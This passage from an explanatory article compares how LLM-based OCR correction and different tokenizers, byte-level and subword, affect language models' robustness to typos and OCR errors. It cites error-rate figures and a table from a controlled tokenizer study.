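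Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max lowered the error rate on every engine's output, by an average of 44.5% and 43.5% respectively. The smaller Qwen3 model and GPT-4o improved the worst transcripts but made the two cleanest worse. Clean text has few errors to fix, so even a few needless changes can outweigh the corrections.

How much a model can repair also depends on the kind of error. EasyOCR and Tesseract had similar error rates before correction, but Gemini removed about two thirds of EasyOCR's errors and only a third of Tesseract's. Presumably more of Tesseract's mistakes had destroyed the information needed to recover the text.

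Both strong models lowered the word error rate by about 60% on average, even more than the character error rate, which should help any model that works with tokens. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* also reports significantly better search results on corrected text. But neither error rate distinguishes a visible mistake from a fluent wrong guess, like the false date that Qwen2.5 produced from a garbled receipt. A strong corrector probably leaves fewer errors, but with a larger share that are hard to notice.

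### Reading letters or bytes

A model can avoid re-segmentation by using single characters as tokens, or single bytes, the units in which computers store text. ByT5, a byte-level model, has a vocabulary of 259 tokens and reads each unaccented English letter as one token. If someone types "doctro" for "doctor", two of the word's six tokens change in ByT5, while multilingual BERT's tokenizer replaces the single token "doctor" with "doc" and "##tro".

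Reading characters leaves the model with more usable information after a typo, and Tao and colleagues found that a character-reading model kept more of its clean score than three subword models. But it offers no protection against an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit. Pruthi and colleagues also attacked recurrent classifiers with one chosen edit per sentence. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 32.6% for the classifier that read letters, and from 79.2% to 58.6% for the one that read whole words. Nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" gives a whole-word model the same "unknown" token, but each one gives a letter-reading model a different input, so the attacker has more inputs to try.

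Altıntaş and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on ordinary errors, because their fourteen models, each with about a billion parameters, differ only in the tokenizer. They asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, such as how many legs a cow has, in five languages. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that occur in real text. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each model lost on altered English questions, and its accuracy on clean questions in all languages and subjects.

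| Tokenizer | Neighbouring keys | OCR errors | Missing letter | Missing space | Other typos | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 19 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 17 | 80 |
| TokenMonster | 22 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 76 |
| Comma | 5 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 20 | 8 | 87 |
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | 24 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 11 | 83 |
| Average of all fourteen | 18 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 84 |

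In English, the byte-level model was no better than average except on missing letters. It did better in other languages, losing 13% on Turkish questions with neighbouring-key errors and 11% on Chinese questions with OCR errors, compared with an average loss of 24% on each. Over all thirteen tests of this kind, it lost 18%, compared with an average of 22%, and tied for the best result with two subword tokenizers, TokenMonster and Comma. English has about 28 altered questions for each type of change, so one answer moves a score by three or four points, and most of the differences in the table could be chance.

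Reading bytes also takes more computation. ByT5 uses 4.40 tokens for an average English word, while the other thirteen tokenizers use 1.14 to 1.75, so a model has to process sequences two and a half to four times as long. ByT5's lower accuracy on clean text may be partly due to the experiment's design, because every model trained on the same number of tokens, which amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 216 to 477 gigabytes for the others.

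TokenMonster shows that a subword tokenizer can be robust too. Its 32,000-entry vocabulary comes from English text alone, yet its model lost the least accuracy when averaged over all kinds of alteration, including changes of style and formatting. Altıntaş and colleagues think this is because it nearly always splits a given word in the same way. For example, it has one token for "hello" with or without a space before it, while many tokenizers have two. However, its model also had the lowest accuracy of the fourteen on unaltered text.

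For character errors, the researchers' results suggest that a larger model helps about as much as the best choice of tokenizer, although they conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss on noisy English questions fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 15% at 1 billion and 9% at 7 billion. Across the fourteen tokenizers at a single model size, it ranged from 10% to 19%.

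They also tried a published method that calculates the probability of each next byte from an ordinary subword model, with no retraining. For the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, the method reduced the loss from noise from 25% to 19% in the other languages but left it at 16% in English. Accuracy on clean questions dropped from 86% to 65%, and a test on 40 questions took several hours instead of a few minutes.
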